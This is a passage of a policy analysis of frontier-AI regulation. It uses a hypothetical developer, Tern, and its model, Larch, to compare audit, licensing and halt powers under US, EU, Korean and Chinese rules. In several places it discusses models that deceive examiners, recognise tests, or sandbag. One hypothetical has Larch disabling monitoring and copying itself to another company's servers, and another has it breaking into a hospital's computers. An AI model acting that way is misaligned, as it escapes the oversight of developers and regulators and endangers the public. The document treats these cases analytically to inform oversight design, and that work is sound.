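The illustrative clause leaves most of the work to "the regulator", which must devise undisclosed tests, edit Larch's activations, score Tern's predictions and refuse permission if any prediction fails. No institution does all of this today. Under recent US laws, examiners mainly check whether a company has followed its own published safety plan, and an accountant could do much of that with a copy of the plan, Tern's records and a few interviews.

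### What an examiner of internals needs

To check an understanding report, an examiner needs white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. An examiner who can only send Larch questions cannot switch off a component and see what changes. The examiner also has to confirm that the weights Tern hands over are the ones its customers use, since Tern could otherwise submit a different model that is easier to explain.

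The work also takes computing power. A public body could afford to run Larch, whose 600 gigabytes of weights fit on a few large servers, but extracting features from a model of that size would cost much more. An examiner who cannot pay for this has to borrow Tern's tools, which lets Tern control what the examiner can see. Hatheway (2026) reports in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

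Qualified staff are scarce too. According to Hatheway, nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Few of those researchers specialize in interpretability.

The examiner's independence from the developer matters more here than in an ordinary audit, because the examiner has more discretion. The examiner can check whether Tern ran the tests it promised, but must judge whether Tern's explanation of Larch's refusals is good enough, and researchers have no agreed benchmark for that. An examiner who hopes for another contract next year can resolve every doubt in Tern's favour without lying.

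Finally, somebody must be able to stop a release when the explanation fails, because a critical report might embarrass Tern but would not keep Larch off the market.

### What public bodies can do now

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the broadest legal powers. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it demand documents about a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint outside experts. Source code alone would reveal little about Larch, because what Larch has learned is in its weights. The article does not mention weights, but its wording is probably broad enough to cover them.

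Article 93 lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse to cooperate. But developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. Tern could put Larch on the market first, and the Commission would then have to find grounds for acting.

The UK AI Security Institute has strong technical staff. Its researchers helped run the sandbagging contest described earlier, in which some auditors had access to model internals. But no statute lets the institute demand a company's model or block its release, so companies decide how much access to give.

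The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also depends on voluntary agreements. Hatheway reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced expanded agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on top of those with Anthropic and OpenAI. It concentrates on national security risks and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Hatheway doubts that it is independent of the industry, even if its tests are rigorous. Companies can refuse its requests, which gives it a reason not to ask for much. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Department of Energy demand model weights, but Congress has not passed it.

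The White House has begun to vet models before release. In May it was considering a working group of officials and executives to design the process, possibly with intelligence officials in charge of the reviews. IAPP's *A View from DC* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June that signalled more oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security. The government cleared GPT-5.6 the same month under an officially voluntary framework.

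The process may be less voluntary than it sounds. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI gives no examples, and it wants Congress to replace this practice with a law. If the claim is true, federal officials can already stop a release in practice, but Tern has no published standard to meet and a court would have little to review.

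No country in this comparison has a licensing agency for frontier AI, though other industries show how one could work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can refuse a licence, keeps inspectors at power plants and charges operators for its costs. An AI agency with similar powers could require applicants to give it white-box access to their models. It would still have to compete with AI companies for the few people who can use that access well.

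ARI proposes that government teams test each covered company's models and that a standing group of inspectors examine its safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. ARI wants dedicated funding and hiring authority for this work because it sees no healthy market of private examiners yet. But its standards concern capabilities and conduct, and companies would express their danger thresholds as model behaviour or test results, so the examiners would have no specific duty to look at internals.

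### Private examiners in the laws of 2026

State legislators have mostly turned to private examiners. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, through Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state's House passed it by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits begin a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

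According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports whether the company complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and makes recommendations. If Tern's framework does not mention model internals, the auditor has nothing to check about them. If Tern has promised an interpretability study, the auditor can confirm that the study took place but does not have to decide whether Tern now understands Larch.

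Auditors need few qualifications. They must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other. James and Chase Malackowski point out in The Korea Times that there is no licence or registry for these auditors, and no board to discipline bad ones.

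The Malackowskis also see no obvious candidate to judge compliance. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written plan, but would have to add frontier-model expertise to their methods. Specialist testing groups have that expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis think the act rules out groups with such ties, though a research tie is not always a financial interest. They founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from the new profession they recommend, but their description of the gap seems right.

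California addressed part of that gap in two laws that the governor signed on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must describe their methods, which could include interpretability. However, developers don't have to hire these organisations, and the law gives the organisations no right of access to models. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case.

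An earlier version would also have created a state commission to write safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the commission's removal in August but still considered a state framework for verifiers premature.

The second California law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes fees, disclosures and rules of conduct, but no test of technical skill. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final digest mentions such a ban only during the auditor's work on the audit.

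The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would give private examiners more power. It would require an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois, for frontier developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The verifier could demand unredacted records, staff interviews, access to systems and any other information reasonably necessary for its work.

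The bill does not explicitly give verifiers access to model weights. But if Commerce had approved a verifier's plan to test models by editing their activations, the verifier would have a good argument that it needed the weights. Tern could impose reasonable security rules, and the verifier's report would have to describe any important limits on its access. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

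Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, whereas a statute would lock in one method. This is an advantage for testing understanding, because researchers quickly found weaknesses in tests with planted flaws.

The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and was still under revision in November. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the Illinois act among the state laws the bill is meant to preempt. If Congress passed the bill soon, it could displace the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

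### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit took on trust, since two auditors can give the same verdict on very different evidence. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems over a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. No current audit goes beyond this level. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess the company as a whole. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

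AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, auditors would verify continuously and could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes and staff that fits the scope and level of the audit. They also want a finding to lapse when its main assumptions are no longer true, because a change to a model can make it misleading within days.

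A claim about internals would probably need at least AAL-2. At AAL-1, Tern could give the auditors its own account of Larch's refusal mechanism and a selection of its measurements. At AAL-2, they would have access to the weights and could repeat the interventions themselves. That would support a narrow claim, for example that switching off a component halves the number of refusals. They might still have to rely on Tern's assurance that it had not trained Larch to produce clean readings. To check that, they would need a full training history and some way to detect false records, which probably means AAL-3 or AAL-4.

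Even an AAL-4 audit could not show that Larch has no mechanism for deceiving its examiners. The audit would rule out deception by Tern, but Larch might be deceiving Tern too, and the interpretability tools would still have limits even with complete access.

### When companies choose their examiners

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to be lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under the leading proposals developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It finds the same flaw in Connecticut's pilot programme, which can approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help companies in court.

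Suppose one licensed verifier insists on testing Larch's activations and another accepts good scores on behavioural tests. Tern would have a reason to hire the more lenient one, which would give the stricter one a reason to relax its methods. The competition that Fathom values could therefore weaken the tests. California's SB 813 prohibits fees that depend on the result, as does the FRONTIER Act for its annual compliance audits, but a dissatisfied client can still hire someone else the following year.

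Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat show how much this can matter. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment does not show how much each change helped, because it made them together. Emissions are also easy to remeasure, whereas two examiners of Larch's internals might honestly disagree.

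ARI would adopt some of the same remedies. Developers would pay examination fees into a fund run by the regulator, and examiners would rotate. If a good private market developed, the government would eventually choose one of the two verifiers that examined a company in each area of risk. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer. The cap could not be very low because there are so few frontier companies. A verifier that charged Tern and four other companies the same fee would get 20% of its revenue from Tern.

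The threat of lawsuits could also keep verifiers careful, but the U.S. House of Representatives bill would largely remove it. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The claimant would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless verifier could lose its licence but would owe no damages. Some protection may be justified, because few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. ARI would accept limited protection while government examiners check the same things, and would reduce it once the public depends on private examiners.

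LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay when the model causes harm, so it has a financial reason to examine the model carefully. It might charge Tern less if Tern could explain Larch's refusals. The Malackowskis recall a precedent from 1894, when an insurance investigator opened what became Underwriters Laboratories. Faulty electrical wiring was burning down buildings at the time, and manufacturers insisted that their products were safe.

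However, fires were common enough for insurers to learn from and small enough for them to pay for. An AI catastrophe might be neither. In the earlier invented example, Larch had a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $30 million. If Tern's insurance pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is only

0.00003 × $1,000,000,000 = $30,000

An interpretability study that cut the risk by 90% would reduce the expected damage by $27 million but save the insurer only $27,000, so the insurer would have little reason to pay for it or require it. Legislators could require more coverage, but only up to the amount insurers can pay. Insurers would also have to guess the probability of damage, as a licensing agency would. A lenient insurer could win customers for years before the first large claim.

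US nuclear regulation is a partial precedent for combining insurance with public review. Plant operators must buy private insurance, and they share larger losses through an industry pool up to a legal limit. They also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which examines the design regardless of the insurers' assessment. Insurance could similarly discourage smaller harms from AI, while a public examiner guarded against losses that no insurer could cover.

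### Who could stop a release

Under the FRONTIER Act, an unfavourable report would not by itself keep Larch off the market, although Commerce could make rules about when a company must correct a problem. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, citing a Politico report, describes a competing bill that Anthropic has drafted. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether the conditions for halting a model had been met, and only the department could then ask a court to order the halt. AI companies might pay these evaluators, which would create the same conflict of interest.

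| Proposal | Who orders a halt | Required finding | Time limit and role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew on a fresh finding; courts review the order afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. | An imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The court decides before any halt |
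| ARI | Senior officials named in the law | Severe harm that is present or imminent | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court for an extension |

All three would require the government to show danger, which reverses the burden of proof that Wasil wanted. Suppose a verifier finds that Tern cannot explain why Larch refuses to attack computer networks. That is a serious gap in Tern's knowledge, but it would not justify a halt because it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. To enforce an understanding requirement, Congress would have to create a separate power to withhold permission.

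Anthropic's position in June was closer to a permission system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei compared frontier models with aircraft and wanted the government to block releases that "do not meet high standards of safety". A framework that Anthropic published with the essay would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to the company's most capable models and broad freedom to publish their disagreements, but it does not specify access to weights. Anthropic told reporters that its draft bill represents the framework, but the draft would require Commerce to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to prove that a plane is safe before selling it.

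The burden of proof matters in court because the evidence about internals is uncertain. Judges can order a company to produce its weights and can stop it from releasing a model, but they have no interpretability staff and rely on expert witnesses. US federal judges decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough to admit, partly by considering its error rate and whether other specialists accept it. Nobody has measured how often interpretability tools miss deception that arose naturally. That gap would help Tern if Commerce had to use Larch's activations to prove that the model was dangerous, but would hurt Tern if it had to prove that the model was safe. Courts may be better suited to reviewing whether an expert agency reached a reasonable decision than to judging the explanation themselves.

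A national examiner cannot control a model that a company trains and uses abroad. The consortium that Miotti and Wasil proposed would avoid this problem, but no international body now has the power to inspect a frontier model or stop its release. The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material under agreements with states. The agency can report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot close a plant.

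States would find white-box access harder to accept than nuclear inspections. Inspectors can measure uranium without taking it away, but anyone who copies Larch's weights can run the model themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could examine the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality, which would reduce the risk of theft. Governments that regard frontier models as military assets would probably still refuse to admit foreign examiners. An international body could more realistically agree on common tests and have each country's own examiners run them.

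## What frontier-AI laws in force require instead

No frontier-AI law in force requires a developer to explain how its model works. California and the EU require developers to assess the dangers of their most capable models and describe what they do about those dangers. New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. All three let developers choose most of the evidence. Tern, a hypothetical developer, has never studied the internals of its model Larch and cannot explain any of the model's behaviour. Tern earns more than $500 million a year and used more than 10^26 operations to train Larch, so it would have to comply with the strictest parts of each law.

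### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a company of Tern's size must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

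The framework must describe how Tern approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards Tern then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Tern sets the thresholds and decides how to measure them. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

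By the time it releases Larch, Tern must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It sends summaries of any assessment of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public does not see them. A developer with less revenue has to publish only basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

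SB 53 mentions model weights only in connection with theft and tampering, and does not mention activations or interpretability. Tern could promise in its framework to study Larch's internals, but its lawyers would probably advise against it, because a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

The act addresses deception by models only after it happens. If Larch used deceptive techniques to subvert Tern's controls, Tern would have to report this within 15 days of discovering it, provided that it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that never examines its models' internals will probably discover fewer such incidents, and the act does not require it to examine them. The act also prohibits Tern from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so claiming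 to understand Larch would be risky.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate (2026) lists the same ten subjects but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office does not approve models before release, but from 2028 it will send the governor and legislature an annual report that may recommend changes to the act.

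The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 came closer to a safety standard. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Tern still might not have had to explain how Larch works. An early text from the New York State Senate required developers to describe in detail how they tested for unreasonable risk, so they could have relied on behavioural tests. The amended act repeals that version and imposes transparency and reporting duties, but no such ban on deployment. Illinois's act has a similar framework and adds the audits described earlier.

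### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. It applies extra duties to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

Article 55 requires the provider (the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market) to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the timetable. New models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.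 Older models must comply by August 2027.

Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep, including the relevance of a model's different parameters, "as applicable", but this is not a requirement to understand the model. A provider could explain every parameter in a credit-scoring formula that has a dozen, each attached to something like income or age, but nobody could do this for each of Larch's 300 billion. The standard documentation form that accompanies the Act, as the Future of Life Institute summarises it, covers the architecture, size, training method and design rationale, none of which reveals what Larch learned.

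Article 55 also does not specify how much testing and mitigation is enough. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the Commission. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

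Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that they comply with the Act. Samwald and colleagues say that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under Article 55, regulators presume that a company complies only if it follows formal European standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as also offering this "presumption of conformity", which seems to overstate its benefit.

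### How a provider decides that a risk is acceptable

The code comes closer than any US statute to requiring a developer to justify its claim that a model is safe. A company that signs it may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others.

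For each of the four, the company defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is sound. It must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability or safeguards that someone could get around.

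Suppose Tern's highest tier for cyberattacks begins at 60 successes in 100 simulated attacks, after fine-tuning. Larch succeeds in 40. Tern adds a margin of 10 because its testers may have missed some of Larch's ability. The total of 50 is still below the tier, so Tern judges the risk acceptable. Every number in this argument comes from Larch's behaviour or from Tern's choice of threshold and margin.

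Tern would also have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the code allows a qualitative answer such as "moderate". A qualitative answer avoids the main difficulty with the numerical limits in *Affirmative safety*, but it is much harder to check. If Larch had succeeded in 55 attacks, Tern could have moved the tier to 70, provided it recorded and explained the change. The Commission's AI Office sees the full framework and might object, but Tern makes the initial judgement.

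Tern must give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and identifies foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. Barnett and Thiergart similarly wanted developers to declare their assumptions, but they wanted the declarations published, whereas the public sees at most a summary of the Model Report. Tern must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that others can interpret the results themselves. The code does not require comparable samples of activations.

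Tern normally has to submit the report by the time it puts Larch on the market. If the AI Office believes Tern is acting in good faith, Tern can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it promptly sends its justification for accepting the risks. The code does not make Tern wait for the office to agree. Like the licensing proposals, the code requires affirmative evidence of safety, but it lets the company decide whether that evidence is good enough.

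### Where the code mentions model internals

The safety chapter never uses the word "interpretability". Several provisions deal with access to a model's internals or with its written reasoning, but few impose a firm duty.

| Provision | What it covers | Whether it is obligatory |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators' access to activations, gradients and other technical details | "As appropriate" |
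| Appendix 3.5 | Similar access for independent evaluators | "As appropriate", with exceptions |
| Appendix 1.3 | Lack of explainability as a possible source of risk | The company considers it but does not have to fix it |
| Measure 3.5 | Independent evaluators' access to chains of thought after release | Yes, if available, unless the model is no riskier than an accepted one |
| Measure 5.1 | Making chains of thought more transparent, and quantitative guarantees about behaviour | No; both are examples of safeguards |
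| Measure 7.5 | Telling the AI Office that a chain of thought has become harder to read | Only as an example of information that may be relevant |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces that represent a model's "inner workings" | No; an example of good testing |
| Measure 10.1 | A detailed description of the architecture | Yes, if the AI Office asks |

Chains of thought are outputs, so only the two provisions on evaluators' access apply to the model's internals. They cover activations as well as gradients, which indicate how small changes inside the model would affect its output.

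How much these provisions require depends on the word "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. So if an examiner needs activations to assess a risk, the company has to provide them. Tern could argue that its examiners do not need them, citing *AuditBench*, in which the best tool for finding hidden behaviours did not read internals. An examiner could reply that a model may recognise a test without saying so, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, and that only the model's activations would reveal this.

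Even if the examiner won this argument, Tern would only have to provide access. The code does not require evaluators to use the activations, and it does not make release depend on what they find. It suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, which is short for studying an unfamiliar frontier model's internals. Tern can also release Larch without independent evaluators if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must account for the extra uncertainty.

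Under the code, a company can skip some duties for a model that is no riskier than an older "safe reference model" if the company has "sufficient visibility" into the older model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and tendencies. A company is assumed to have this visibility into every model it developed itself. Proponents of an understanding requirement would reject that assumption, because Tern would count as having sufficient visibility into Larch even if it could not explain anything Larch does.

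The code could come to require interpretability without an amendment. Signatories must use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as the forefront of relevant research. Anthropic already uses activations to study whether its models detect tests, so the AI Office could argue that a serious test for deception now includes examining activations. The argument is plausible because the code also requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during evaluations. But Tern could again cite *AuditBench* to argue that interpretability methods are not good enough to be the standard.

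### Why a right to an explanation is different

EU law does not currently require frontier models to be interpretable. The claim that it does confuses the rules for those models with rights that protect people from unexplained decisions. These rights would help someone whose loan application a bank rejected using an AI model, but they do not require the model's developer to understand how it works.

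Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank can make such a decision about a customer only in certain cases, such as when the decision is necessary to enter into a contract or the customer explicitly consents. In those cases, the customer can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 gives her a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, while Article 22 does not mention explanations.

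In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered what that information has to include, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could work this out for Rosa with a behavioural test, by raising the income in her application and running Larch again, and the result could be a useful explanation for her.

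The AI Act has its own rules on explanation for systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. Article 86 gives Rosa a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The bank, not Tern, owes her this explanation. The transparency duty in Article 13, described earlier, also covers only high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027.

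These duties can still put some pressure on Tern, because a company that builds a loan-screening product on Larch will need information from Tern to comply. Article 53 requires Tern to give such companies a good understanding of Larch's "capabilities and limitations", which Tern could do with test results and warnings about known errors. If Tern offered Larch only as a programming assistant, Article 13 would generally not apply, however dangerous Larch's capabilities were.

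South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, more explicitly allows for what a company may be unable to explain. Businesses that offer AI for high-impact uses, such as loans and medical care, must prepare a plan for explaining the system's final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used to train the system, but only as far as is technically feasible. This limit is reasonable for a bank, because otherwise nobody could comply using a neural network. It also makes the duty weakest for the models that are hardest to explain, which an understanding requirement would keep off the market.

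The Korean act has a separate safety duty for systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life cycle and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. Like Article 55 of the AI Act, this duty does not require developers to explain a system's internals.

### China's filing rules

China comes closer to a permission system, but its regulators mainly judge what a model writes. Under the country's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with regulators before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The measures do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

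China's cybersecurity standards committee described the tests in guidance issued in 2024. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A later national standard takes a similar approach. Much of the testing concerns political content and discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. A deceptive model could also pass if it recognised the test.

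Article 19 of the interim measures is the closest any of these laws comes to an understanding requirement. If regulators ask during an inspection, a provider must explain its training data and the mechanism of its algorithm. Read literally, this could require Tern to explain how Larch produces its answers. But the measures do not specify how detailed the explanation must be, and the descriptions companies publish when they file algorithms are usually short and general. Tern could say that Larch is a neural network that predicts the next token and describe how it trained the network to refuse certain requests. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a 2024 policy document updated in 2025, treats poor explainability as a risk and recommends research on it, but it is not binding.

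### Whether Tern could release Larch

Tern could release Larch under every one of these laws without being able to explain it.

| Rules | Could Tern release Larch? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Tern publishes its framework and a report on Larch |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | The same, with more detail in the framework |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Tern evaluates Larch and mitigates systemic risks |
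| EU code of practice | Yes, if Tern signs | Tern finds the risks acceptable and justifies this to the AI Office |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Tern manages Larch's risks and explains high-impact decisions where feasible |
| China's interim measures | Yes, after filing | Larch passes tests of its answers |

Tern's ignorance could seriously weaken its case only under the code, and whether it does depends on what Larch can do. If Larch is too weak to evade human control, Tern can call the risk of loss of control acceptable without knowing what Larch would attempt. Hubinger would probably accept this reasoning as long as Tern had fine-tuned Larch before measuring its abilities.

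Suppose instead that the tests show Larch could disable Tern's monitoring and copy itself to another company's servers. Tern must argue either that its safeguards would stop Larch or that Larch would not try. It has no evidence from Larch's internals for the second argument, and good behaviour in tests is weak evidence when the model may recognise them. The code lets companies include a model's tendencies in their risk tiers but does not require it. A careful company would conclude that it could not justify the release without better safeguards, but a less careful one could submit a weak justification, release Larch and wait for the AI Office to object.

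Tern's ignorance would also matter after an accident. If Larch broke into a hospital's computers, the code would give Tern five days to send the AI Office an initial report. A later report would have to include a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the break-in and the factors that contributed to them, such as the inputs and any failed safeguards. This resembles Hubinger's suggestion that companies explain exactly why each failure occurred, but Tern would have to report only "to the best of their knowledge", as Samwald and colleagues put it. Tern could report the instructions Larch received, the commands it sent and the filter that missed them. It would have to reassess the risk, but it could then repair the filter and keep selling Larch without finding out what inside the model had produced the commands.

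## Why legislators have not required understanding

Before California settled for requiring disclosure, its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Neither the bill that Wiener introduced in California nor the one that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to explain how a model works, so the state's legislators did not reject such a requirement. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill came closer by letting the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, but it would not require the developer to explain them.

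Officials have given public reasons for weakening or blocking general safety standards. The reasons for leaving out model internals come mostly from researchers and company executives, so applying them to legislators takes some guesswork.

### The safety determination in the first draft

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, after allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon and causing $500 million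 of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

Before training, Larch would have had no weights to test, so Tern would have had to compare it with existing models. Tern could have made the determination if it expected Larch to score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. It would then have certified its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury. A company trying to build the most capable model in the world could not honestly have done this.

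Without the determination, Tern could still have trained Larch, but it would have needed protection against theft, a way to shut Larch down and a written safety protocol. It could not have begun training if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or Larch itself, would use Larch's hazardous capabilities to cause a catastrophe. After training, Tern would have tested Larch and considered the determination again.

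The determination concerned a model's capabilities, which Hubinger thinks examiners can measure. The bill also required the tests to account for fine-tuning by outside experts, much as he recommends. If Larch could not cause a catastrophe even after fine-tuning, nobody would have to know what it intended. But for a model with hazardous capabilities, the draft's rule on release addressed only the risk that "an individual" would use them, not the risk that the model would act on its own.

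### From assurance to care

The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced the February text's "shall" with "may", making it optional for developers to determine whether a model qualified for what the bill now called a "limited duty exemption". Making the determination optional changed little in practice, because a developer that did not claim the exemption still had all the other duties.

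In June, an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption altogether. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists this among several changes meant to clarify and strengthen the bill. That description was reasonable, because without the exemption a developer could no longer avoid the main duties by predicting before training that its model would be harmless. By then the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

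The more important retreat came in August, when Wiener dropped the requirement that a developer's safety protocol provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. Developers would instead have to take "reasonable care". TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the new wording among changes that followed suggestions from Anthropic. Developers would also submit ordinary statements instead of disclosing test results under threat of perjury.

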